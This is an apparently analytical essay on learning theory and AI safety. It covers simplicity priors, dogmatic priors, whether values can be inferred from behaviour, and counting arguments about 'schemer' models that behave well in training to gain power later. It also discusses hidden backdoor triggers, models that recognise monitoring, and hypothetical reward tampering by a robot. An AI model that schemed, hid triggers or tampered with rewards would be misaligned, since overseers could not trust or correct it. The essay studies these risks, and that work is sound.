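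Under this prior, some algorithms do better than others if there are enough points to search. For example, suppose two functions are each 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. If the 1 is at the first point, a program of fixed length can describe the function, however many points there are. If the 1 is at an arbitrary point among a million, the program typically has to be about 20 bits longer to specify the position. The first function therefore gets much more weight, even though both have the same values in a different order, and this violates the condition under which all algorithms are equal.

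But Everitt and colleagues also prove that, for any search algorithm, the expected number of tries needed to find a maximum grows in proportion to the number of points. This is because of functions like the two above, which they call needle-in-a-haystack functions. On a million points, such a function takes about 20 bits plus a constant to describe, whereas a random yes-or-no function takes about a million bits. Together, these functions therefore make up at least a fixed share of the prior, regardless of the number of points. Yet every try returns 0 until the search finds the needle, which takes about 500,000 tries on average if all positions are equally likely.

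They reach a similar result in another way for any search algorithm that a computer can run. A short program can find the function on which the algorithm does worst by simulating the algorithm on every possible function. Describing this worst function therefore takes only the algorithm's code and a fixed number of extra bits. So a simple algorithm has a simple worst case, and a prior that favours simplicity cannot make that case negligible as the search space grows.

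Everitt and colleagues warn against overstating these limits, because the constants may be tiny. For an algorithm with a 100-bit description, the bound guarantees only that it must search a share of the points on the order of 2^(−100), so one algorithm may still be far faster than another in practice. The results do establish that simplicity alone is not enough for efficient search. For example, it would not let a red team efficiently guess an arbitrary password that makes a model misbehave. Predicting the model's behaviour on a random input is easier, because the answer "it will behave well" is wrong for only one input in a million.

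### The choice of language

The length of a description depends on the language. Among polynomials modulo 19, f(x) = x is about as simple as a function can be. The function that gives 0 for inputs from 0 to 9 and 10 for inputs from 10 to 18 is easy to write in an ordinary programming language, but any cubic matches it on at most six of the 19 inputs. Any prior can count as a preference for simplicity in a language that gives short names to the favoured hypotheses, such as a three-bit name to one with probability 1/8.

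For prediction, the usual reply is that the choice of language doesn't matter much in the long run. A program written in one general-purpose language also runs in another if one adds a translator of fixed length. Changing the language therefore changes all complexities and the number of prediction errors by at most a constant each. The constants may be large, but they don't grow with the data.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that this reply fails for agents that act. They study AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which uses a Solomonoff-style prior over environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. What they call a dogmatic prior gives high probability to a world that looks ordinary as long as the agent follows a particular policy, but gives it zero reward forever if it ever deviates.

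Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the agent gives odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the punishing world over the ordinary one. Disobeying has an expected reward of at most 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the ordinary world would give the agent the maximum reward from then on. An agent that expects more than 0.1 from obeying will therefore obey. While it does, both worlds produce the same observations, so the odds remain 10 to 1 and the agent never discovers its mistake, although it could tell the worlds apart by disobeying once.

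A change of language this harmful can look small. In Leike and Hutter's construction, any program for the original machine runs on the dogmatic one with at most four extra bits if the threshold is 0.1. In the other direction, the translator must include a description of the policy, which is short for a simple policy such as always doing nothing. Leike and Hutter regard the languages in their proofs as unnatural, but they add that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one, and that requiring short translators to some reference language just replaces the choice of language with the choice of reference.

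The dogmatic prior harms an agent much more than a predictor because a predictor sees the next item whatever it predicted, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, but its prior keeps it on a policy that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin. If the same agent cared only about its next reward, it would predict well, because the threat of later punishment would not deter it.

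More exploration is a partial remedy, though it is poorly suited to an agent that controls something like a power grid. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the real one. An agent with a dogmatic prior would then sometimes disobey and learn that nothing terrible happens. But Leike and Hutter point out that one exploring agent with a proven guarantee has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can even satisfy the guarantee by walking into a trap it can't escape, because it then quickly learns the best policy available inside the trap.

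### Learning the prior from experience

A prior's track record cannot justify it by itself, although people usually defend priors this way. Ebtekar and colleagues showed this by treating a series of problems as one large learning problem. Wolpert's theorem also applies to scientists who choose among algorithms, as well as to the algorithms themselves.

The lines and the cubics that begin x³ − 4x² are two classes of 361 functions each, defined on 19 inputs. No line agrees with any of these cubics on more than three inputs, so a learner restricted to the wrong class gets at most three of the 19 inputs right.

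Safety arguments often rely on past results too. Suppose a developer trusts a monitor on a new model because it worked on the previous five. Each model is an input, and its label is "worked" or "failed". The developer needs a reason to expect the sixth label to match the others, such as a shared architecture, and a reason to think that architecture affects whether the monitor works. If the new model is the first that can recognise when it is being monitored, the results from the previous five are weak evidence.

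Ebtekar and colleagues direct the same objection at Goldblum and colleagues, who argue that learning works because real data and neural networks share a bias toward low complexity. Ebtekar and colleagues ask what the complexity is relative to and why anyone should prefer it. They hold that justifying that preference by its past success only raises the problem again.

### Two ways of justifying a bias

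Ebtekar and colleagues propose replacing simplicity with accessibility. They favour predictors that a short program can specify from an information vantage point, meaning all the information a person or machine already has. Someone with no information about *Hamlet* needs the whole text, perhaps compressed, to specify the play. Someone with an internet connection needs only a short download command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only its title.

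On this account, f(x) = x is a better guess than the cubic because it was available sooner. A simple program could have picked f(x) = x after the first observation, that input 4 has label 4. A program could have picked this cubic before seeing all three observations only if it already contained equivalent information.

Their main theorem compares Solomonoff induction from a vantage point q with any other predictor p on data x:

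loss of Solomonoff induction − loss of p ≤ I(p : x | q) + c.

Here I(p : x | q) is the information about x that p's code contains and q lacks, and c is a constant that depends only on the reference computer. A predictor whose code contains next year's football results will outperform one without them, but only because somebody put them there. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no small program can create such information from nothing. They conclude that no realistic predictor can do substantially better than theirs, though they admit that theirs might still predict badly.

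This largely answers the complaint that the choice of language is arbitrary, since the vantage point includes every language its owner can use. It helps less with safety, because the guarantee is about regret. If no accessible predictor foresees a disaster, the ideal predictor has almost no regret even though the disaster happens. A forecaster who has to predict something can reasonably ignore predictors that nobody could have built, but a developer who can't foresee what a system will do can choose not to deploy it.

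Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the demand for a universal bias. They argue that the no-free-lunch theorems treat learning algorithms as taking only data as input, whereas many standard algorithms also require a model, a hypothesis class that the user chooses for the problem. It is then reasonable to ask only that such an algorithm do as well as possible relative to its model.

This gives a reason to prefer cross-validation to its reverse, even though Wolpert's theorem makes them equal on average. It also gives a reason to choose the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the data over the one with the most. Given a small enough class and enough data, the hypothesis with the fewest errors is close to the best in the class, and the one with the most is close to the worst. This holds for every such class, so it doesn't require assuming that the world as a whole is favorable to learning. The user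 still has to judge, from knowledge of the case, whether the class suits the problem.

The two proposals conflict mainly over systems whose users can't supply a suitable model. An engineer calibrating a pressure sensor knows enough physics to defend a small class of curves, but nobody can write down a comparable class for everything people might ask of a general-purpose language model. Ebtekar and colleagues say they want a general account because the necessary assumptions become more complex and harder to defend as tasks become more varied. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's approach nevertheless seems more useful for reviewing a safety claim, because it requires the developer to name and defend the class.

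### What a safety claim inherits

A safety claim about untested situations can be no more credible than the hypothesis class or prior behind it. Suppose developers are 80% confident in a rule for when a system is safe, and give the other 20% to a rival rule that agrees with it in every situation they can test. If they then claim an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence, they are assuming the favoured rule is correct and leaving out their 20% doubt about it, which none of their tests can reduce.

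A record of good predictions is also weak support for a prior intended for safety work. Suppose a model accepts a million different prompts, and at most one of them is a hidden trigger for dangerous behaviour. Before testing, one analyst puts the probability that a trigger exists at 1/2 and another puts it at 1/1,000. Both consider every prompt equally likely to be the trigger. Testers then try 500,000 prompts and find nothing.

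| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a trigger before testing | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Total log loss over 500,000 predictions | 0.4 bits | 0.0007 bits |
| Probability that the next prompt is harmless | above 99.9999% | above 99.9999% |
| Probability of a trigger after testing | 1 in 3 | about 1 in 2,000 |

Both analysts have predicted almost perfectly, and their scores differ by less than half a bit. Yet the first should probably refuse to release the model, while the second might release it. A Bayesian could correctly object that the cost of a disaster belongs in the decision and not in the prior, but the decision still requires the probability of a trigger, and half a million good predictions have done little to show which analyst is right about it. A preference for short descriptions doesn't settle this either, since a trigger adds only about 20 bits to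 the description of a safe model. Such a preference may also favour the wrong account of what people value. To resolve their disagreement, the analysts would need another kind of evidence, such as an inspection of the training data for signs that somebody had planted a trigger.

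## Whether human values can be inferred from behaviour

An AI system that acts for people has to learn what they want, and nobody can write all of that down. Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms try to infer it by observing a person's actions and looking for a reward function (a rule that scores states or actions) that would explain them. Most of these algorithms assume that the person picks the best action, apart from random slips.

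People also make systematic mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most observers would say the student wanted to finish on time and underestimated the work. An algorithm that allows only for random mistakes can't draw that conclusion. It can't distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

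An algorithm that infers values from behaviour has two unknowns: what the person wants and how the person turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They also argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help. If they are right, inferring values is harder than prediction, where that preference does help.

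### Any reward function fits any behaviour

A policy π gives a person's action in every situation. A planner p is a function that turns a reward function R into a policy, and it captures the person's biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer would give no new information.

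Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

Suppose Sam stays up watching television every night. He either prefers going to bed or prefers staying up. A planner assigns an action to each of these preferences, so there are four possible planners: one chooses what Sam prefers, one chooses the opposite, one always chooses staying up and one always chooses going to bed. Combining each preference with each planner gives eight pairs, and Sam stays up under four of them. He prefers bed in two of those four and prefers staying up in the other two. If all eight pairs are equally likely at first, observing Sam leaves the probability that he prefers bed at one half.

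The calculation changes once the planners have unequal weights. By the rules of probability,

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p).

Suppose Sam does what he prefers with probability 0.90, does the opposite with probability 0.02, and follows each of the other two planners with probability 0.04. He then stays up with probability 0.94 if he prefers to and 0.06 if he doesn't, so seeing him stay up favours "prefers staying up" by about 16 to 1. That ratio depends entirely on the probabilities assigned to the planners, which cannot be learned by observing Sam.

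Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward is harmless because it leaves the best action unchanged. Two reward functions can also have the same best actions in one environment and different ones in another, but watching an optimal agent in enough environments resolves this. When the agent may be irrational, the ambiguity is no longer harmless, and watching the agent in more environments does not resolve it. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to another of Hume's arguments, that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be the case without a further premise.

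### The cost of guessing wrong

To find out how much harm a wrong guess can do, Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In one of that paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. If any true reward function and any pattern of corruption are possible, then for every policy π,

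worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. If a state's true reward is r in the first world, with r between 0 and 1, it is 1 − r in the second. The corruption also differs, so that the robot's sensor readings are identical and it cannot tell the two worlds apart. Suppose the robot can shower or bake cakes. In the first world showering is worth 1 and baking 0, and in the second the values are reversed. A robot that showers for a share x of the time has a regret per step of 1 − x in the first world and x in the second, so in one of them its regret is at least ½, half that of the worst possible policy.

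Armstrong and Mindermann treat human behaviour as a corrupted report of what the human wants, and the planner as the source of the corruption. A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer found little novelty in this step and advised them to emphasise their claims about simplicity.

Everitt and colleagues also describe ways to avoid this problem. An ordinary reinforcement learner finds out about the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so it has no other reading to check against the faulty one. Other kinds of data let a robot learn about the shower from elsewhere, for instance by asking someone in the kitchen. If at most q states give corrupt readings, the robot can learn the true reward of any state that it can observe from more than 2q states, because a majority of the readings must be right. With one corrupt state, observing from three states is enough. A single state is enough if the designers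 have made sure that its readings are reliable.

Neither a limit on corruption nor richer data is enough alone. The same paper constructs environments with at most two corrupt states in which a Bayesian agent without the richer data still has nearly the maximum regret, even though it tries to correct for corruption. Everitt and colleagues also note that without the limit, an agent cannot distinguish a world with no corrupt states from one in which all states are corrupt in a consistent way. A limit on the number of corrupt states is plausible for faulty sensors, which tend to fail in particular places. It is less plausible for human biases, because an overconfident person may be overconfident in many settings. Everitt and colleagues accept that irrational behaviour probably requires different assumptions.

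### Why simplicity may not help

Armstrong and Mindermann use three degenerate pairs to challenge the expectation that a simplicity prior would reject strange planners, such as the one that ignores its reward function. The pairs are called degenerate because they are easy to build from any policy and contain no real account of the person. The table applies them to Sam. Its last two rows show an invented "intended" pair, in which Sam would be better off in bed but finds the television hard to leave, and the same pair with its signs reversed.

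| Planner | Reward for bed | Reward for staying up | What an AI maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: stays up whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 0 | 1 | Keep Sam up |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | 0 | −1 | Get Sam to bed |
| Intended: goes to bed only if bed is better by more than 1.5 | 1 | 0 | Get Sam to bed |
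| Intended, reversed: goes to bed only if bed is worse by more than 1.5 | −1 | 0 | Keep Sam up |

All five pairs predict that Sam stays up. The anti-greedy pair leads to the right advice here by luck, but if Sam also stops at red lights, the same pair implies that he would rather drive through them.

The construction in the last row works for any planner p. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function and then plans as p does. The two reversals cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Whatever someone's true planner and reward function are, the opposite pair predicts the same behaviour.

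The proof that degenerate pairs are simple has two steps. First, applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Second, a few more lines of code are enough to build any of the pairs in the first three rows from the policy. The complexity of the degenerate pairs is therefore within a small constant of that of the simplest compatible pair, at least in a programming language where operations such as reversing a sign take little code. The same assumption implies that (p, R) and (−p, −R) have nearly the same complexity.

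This part has strong formal support, but it doesn't establish that a simplicity prior would make a degenerate pair the most probable. Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits to describe and each degenerate pair takes 20 bits more. If the intended pair takes 1,100,000 bits, weights of 2^(−length) make the degenerate pairs overwhelmingly more probable. But if the intended pair is the simplest, the same weights make it 2^20 times, or about a million times, as probable as each degenerate pair.

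The question is then whether the intended pair is much more complex than the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and give three arguments. The first is that human irrationality is intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to get all such quantities right. The second is that judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some participants in a study of risky choices changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. So a description of someone's biases seems to contain information about the person describing them. The third is that people have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences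 from behaviour without finding one.

The NeurIPS reviewer complained that an earlier draft simply assumed the extra complexity, but later wrote that Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation seemed convincing. The argument is still informal, and they point out that formally defining a "reasonable" pair would probably itself solve the problem.

They do rule out some simple fixes. Penalising long running times doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a pair that treats Sam as indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest could still meet that requirement.

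### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected on LessWrong that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe by applying laws to initial conditions, but this explanation has degenerate rivals too. In one, the universe starts as an empty void and the only law is that this exact history happens. In another, the initial conditions contain the whole history and the laws do nothing. Both are only slightly longer than the shortest description of the history. If rivals this short were enough to defeat Occam's razor, the razor would fail in physics as well.

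He also proposed that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy, which is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove. Any program for the indifferent planner has to describe what Sam does. If the shortest such description computes what Sam wants and then applies his biases, the degenerate program contains the intended pair plus extra code, so it is longer. The intricacy of human biases doesn't count against this hypothesis, because it makes Sam's behaviour intricate too.

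A commenter answered that prediction doesn't require the decomposition. A program that predicts everything Sam does is equally useful for prediction whichever pair it contains. The decomposition matters when a system tries to do better than Sam at getting what Sam wants. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also need their decomposition, because they ask what would have happened under other conditions. If the only law is that this history happens, then posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing. The commenter agreed that simplicity alone might fail there too. But he expected physics to consist of simple laws that hold whatever the initial state, and said he would be astonished if people really had a reward function in their heads that drives what they do.

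In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares uncertainty about preferences with uncertainty about physics. No observation could distinguish general relativity from a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as relativity predicts, but it hardly matters which is true, because both give the same predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also agree on everything the person does, but here the difference matters, because an AI that acted on one account might do things that are terrible according to the other.

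In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Armstrong defended the conjecture by comparing programs to compressed files. The intended pair determines both Sam's behaviour and how far each of his actions falls short of the best one. A file containing two largely unrelated pictures must be larger than a file containing only the first. Kokotajlo replied that this begs the question, since the second picture may be easy to derive from the first. Armstrong accepted that this was possible but thought it counted as evidence against it that nobody had found a simple derivation. He added that the decomposition looks simple to people because they have a theory of mind, an ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. This ability feels effortless but is very hard to write as code.

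Kokotajlo is right that the three supporting arguments do not refute his hypothesis. The reversed pair is a more serious problem for him, because it could be almost as simple as the intended pair even if the hypothesis is true. If the intended pair is the simplest of all and reversing both signs adds five bits, the prior favours the intended pair over its opposite by only 32 to 1. The opposite then has a probability of about 3% if there are no other candidates. A double negation in the laws of physics would not change any prediction, but an AI that inferred the reversed pair would work against everything the person values.

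Kokotajlo himself suspects that Occam's razor is insufficient, for a different reason. He expects the best theory of the brain to have many components, with no obvious division into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to debate which components an AI should serve and which it should correct.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring values requires normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward function that nobody can deduce from observations alone. One such assumption is that Sam is fairly good at getting what he wants, which excludes the anti-greedy planner and would normally exclude the reversed pair. Another is that Sam cares about something, which excludes the reward function that is zero everywhere.

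Armstrong grants that two bits of information are enough to rule out the three degenerate pairs, but he expects others almost as bad to take their place, such as one in which Sam is perfectly rational on weekdays and indifferent at weekends. Excluding those takes more information, and he thinks the designers will end up more or less specifying the right pair by hand.

People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree. The theorem applies to them too, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity, which Armstrong says evolution has made similar in everyone. To show how engineers use these assumptions, he gives the example of a filter for clickbait, which he defines roughly as material that people are likely to click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. This definition combines behaviour (clicking) with a judgement about preferences (what people would want to see). Programmers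 add their own assumptions to the filter when they label examples, correct its mistakes and decide when it is good enough. This works as long as users share those assumptions, and may fail for new kinds of material.

Some evidence about an agent's values comes from its internal workings. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, and only an unlikely pair of cards would let him win, but he is betting as though he has them. Alice calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. These opposite motives lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, we could learn from her code whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this requires that a variable called "chance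 of winning" really represents the chance of winning, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tested how well a neural network could infer rewards from behaviour, given a few assumptions. They built simulated agents that move around a 14-by-14 grid, in which seven squares carry a positive or negative reward. One type of agent planned optimally, and five others had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Each of the six also came in a noisy version that sometimes chose worse actions at random. The network had to learn how the agent planned and infer where the rewards were.

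The researchers assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments. This doesn't exclude the reversed pair, so they added one of two further assumptions. In one version, they first trained the network on 7,000 examples with known rewards. In the other, they first trained it to imitate an optimal planner and then adapted it to the agent. The table shows the reward from acting on the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over all 12 types of agent.

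| How the method obtains a planner | Reward collected |
|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal agent | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes a noisily rational agent | 79.7% |
| Network that learns from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Network that starts near optimal, then learns | 86.4% |
| Network that learns without that start | 2.6% |
| Exact planning calculation, no learning | 71.9% |

The network that had neither the optimal start nor an assumption to replace it inferred practically worthless rewards, but it was the best at prediction. When the researchers moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72.4% of an optimal agent's moves, compared with 63.6% for the network with the optimal start. This illustrates the commenter's point to Kokotajlo that a good model of behaviour can contain a useless account of what the agent wants.

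Shah and colleagues were disappointed with the learned planners, because networks plan only approximately. For an optimal agent, the exact calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward and the learned planners between 86% and 89%. They concluded that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases, and recommended combining data with what psychologists know about human error. Learning compares better in their averages, because the exact calculation did very badly with some noisy agents and scored only 8.7% on two of the 12 types. All the agents were simulated, however, and real people's biases may differ between tasks, which would violate the first assumption.

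A known bias can even make a person's values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards close to a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so their behaviour reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which reward is larger.

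### When the planner is known, or nearly known

Knowing the planner still doesn't always identify the reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with infinite data, and whether it matters. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would generate, and g(R) the thing someone wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient if, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

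f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Suppose a courier takes a road on which she has a 50% chance of arriving early. One reward function gives her 10 for arriving early and 0 for arriving late. Another gives her 5 either way. Her expected reward on this road is 5 in both cases, so her behaviour there cannot show which function is correct, and a system that plans only for this road doesn't need to distinguish them. Now suppose a new road raises the chance of arriving early to 90%, and she could instead do another job worth 7 under either function. Under the first function, the new road is worth 9, so she should take it. Under the second, it is still worth 5, so she should do the other job. The ambiguity matters once the system plans for the new road, so a claim that a system has learned someone's values should state where the system will apply them.

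In practice the assumed planner will also be somewhat wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines exactly which errors each standard model of behaviour can tolerate. Some errors are harmless. If someone chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time, a common model of noisy choice implies that tea is better by 1/β, where β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. An analyst who assumes a β twice the true value will infer half the true difference but still rank tea first.

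Other errors are much worse. Shah and colleagues consider a system that explains the student's lateness by a general tendency to overvalue immediate pleasures. The system might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy rewriting it.

Skalse and Abate extended the analysis in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), where they write that a completely accurate model of human behaviour will never be realistically possible. A later paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), analyses both problems together. This work shifts the question from whether inference is possible to which errors a given use can tolerate, which is what a developer has to determine.

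### Whether language supplies the missing assumption

People also write about what they want and the mistakes they have made. Someone who stayed up late, for example, may write that they should have gone to bed. Language models train on a vast number of such judgements, which might seem to contain the information about values that behaviour lacks.

Using people's writing as evidence of their values doesn't change the formal result. Writing is behaviour, so it is part of the policy, and any reward function still fits the enlarged policy with a suitable planner. According to Armstrong (2020), *Learning human preferences*, one of the simplest explanations of human writing is still that people are always rational and that their statements are just more actions, like the speeches of a dishonest politician. On this explanation, if Sam says he regrets staying up, he may be saying so to look responsible.

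Further evidence can make the story that Sam wants to impress his friends less convincing. If he secretly sets a timer to switch the television off at eleven, the story needs an extra motive to explain it. A simplicity prior penalises each added motive, but the indifferent planner needs none, because under that hypothesis the timer is one more thing that Sam does.

Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, developers label a few examples of preferences, beliefs and biases, and these allow an algorithm to interpret the rest of human writing. Once it has a rough idea of what a preference is, it can read a psychology paper as information about preferences instead of as a sequence of words that a psychologist produced. In the pessimistic one, the categories are too tangled for a few examples to separate. For example, the bias that makes irrelevant numbers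 affect prices is formally very close to a matter of taste, and quite unlike racial bias or hindsight bias. The algorithm would then form its own categories, which would match the human ones on the labelled examples but differ elsewhere.

One commenter proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. For instance, people discount the future more heavily in their actions than in their stated preferences, and such a difference may expose a bias. This could reduce the number of labels required, but somebody still has to decide whether a person's actions or approval is closer to what they want, since people may approve of whatever sounds respectable.

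Today's language models, which didn't exist when Armstrong wrote, weaken one of his reasons for pessimism, that an algorithm without a human theory of mind couldn't make use of human writing. A model that predicts such writing well must predict which actions people call mistakes, so it must reproduce much of how people attribute wants and errors. Developers may then be able to state the missing assumption briefly, as "count as a mistake what well-informed people would call a mistake", and leave the details to the model.

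That instruction is still a normative assumption, and the training text doesn't imply it. A model can predict that people would call Sam's late nights a mistake without treating their verdict as a fact about what Sam wants. Using that verdict to guide action is the developers' choice. The text still helps considerably because it supplies most of the assumption's content. Without it, the developers would have to specify each human bias themselves.

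The assumption is most secure where people agree and are well informed, and developers can check it there against human judgements withheld from training. It is weaker where people disagree about what is rational, or where their answers depend on the order of the questions, because the text then supports several incompatible accounts of the same person. If an AI system offers people choices that nobody has faced before, there may be no judgements about those choices for the model to learn from or for developers to check against.

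## What training selects among models that fit the data

Even when developers know exactly what they want from a model, very different models can do equally well in training. AI safety researchers worry especially about schemers, models that behave well in training to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, puts the probability of getting one at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation. Much of his concern comes from a counting argument: if most of the models that fit the training data have some property, the one we get will probably have it too. The argument has to be about how common dangerous models are among those that training tends to produce, because gradient descent, as Shlegeris noted, is not an adversary searching for them.

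### Carlsmith's counting argument

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period over which training pushes the model to earn reward. Carlsmith describes four kinds of model that could score well. The model's goal might be gold coins, something that nearly always comes with gold coins, or the reward itself. The model might also be a schemer, which has a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible over all time and collects coins because doing well in training is a good way to gain power.

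A model of any of the first three kinds needs a fairly specific goal. A schemer's goal could be paperclips, staples or happiness, because almost any long-term goal gives it the same reason to perform well. There are therefore "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring models of other kinds, so, other things equal, training will probably select a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. It assumes that scheming is a good strategy, which he doubts in some cases. For instance, training might keep changing a schemer's goals however well the schemer performs, in which case the schemer would gain little by pretending.

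The strict argument resembles Wolpert's theorem for learning, but gives equal weight to goals instead of functions. Wolpert used equal weights only to compare algorithms, whereas the strict argument uses them to predict what training will produce.

Carlsmith doesn't endorse the strict version, because it neglects how powerfully training selects. Factories build working cars every day, even though almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal that earns high reward. If each step of gradient descent can halve the number of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome this ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. Carlsmith says he made up the ratio, and his figure of a million steps comes from a conversation with a friend. The steps also help only if training favours non-schemers, because a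 step that removes half the schemers and half of everything else leaves the ratio unchanged.

He also doubts that individual goals are the right things to count. Bob's neighbourhood may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if he prefers Mexican food, he may well eat Mexican. Someone who doesn't know Bob's taste might reasonably divide their probability among cuisines instead of restaurants. In the same way, training might favour or disfavour schemers as a class.

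This leaves what Carlsmith calls the hazy counting argument, which is that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. The number of goals still matters, because a model could also score well out of a desire for the laboratory's staff to get raises, but nobody gives this much weight, since it requires one peculiar goal. Carlsmith admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled, but it is the one that persuades him.

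### The same argument about overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function on new inputs, while one that overfits (fits its training examples but fails on new ones) can do almost anything on them. On this reasoning, there are "more" networks that overfit, so training should produce one.

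Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from problems to sums is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828.

The network trains on 992 problems. About 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions answer all of them correctly, and on average these functions get one in 19,999 unseen problems right. About 1 in 10^185,000,000 of these functions gets more than half of the unseen problems right. That share was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to compute, so this estimate uses logarithms.

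Yet networks trained on this task generalise. A wider network can also represent more functions, most of which do badly on new cases, but widening a network usually improves its performance on new cases and never worsens it in the results that Belrose and Pope cite. Training is therefore nothing like drawing at random from the functions that fit. Belrose and Pope also apply their parody to the hazy argument, reasoning that overfitting deserved substantial weight because there seem to be lots of ways to overfit. Many researchers once expected networks with more parameters than examples to overfit, but that expectation turned out to be wrong.

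### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope say both arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that you should give all outcomes equal probability if you have no reason to favour any of them. The principle works for coins and dice because people design them to be fair. Even there, it fails if you divide the outcomes differently. If a die were equally likely to come to rest at any angle, it would often balance on a corner. And if the only two outcomes are "it happens" and "it doesn't", the principle gives every event a probability of 50%.

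*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on LessWrong, makes the point with Bertrand's paradox. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method uses equal weights, and the problem has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord.

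Carlsmith's four kinds of model lead to the same difficulty. If there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other, equal weights on goals make a schemer practically certain. Equal weights on the four kinds of model give 25%, and equal weights on "schemer" and "not a schemer" give 50%. (Carlsmith's own estimate of 25% comes from weighing many considerations, not from dividing one by four.)

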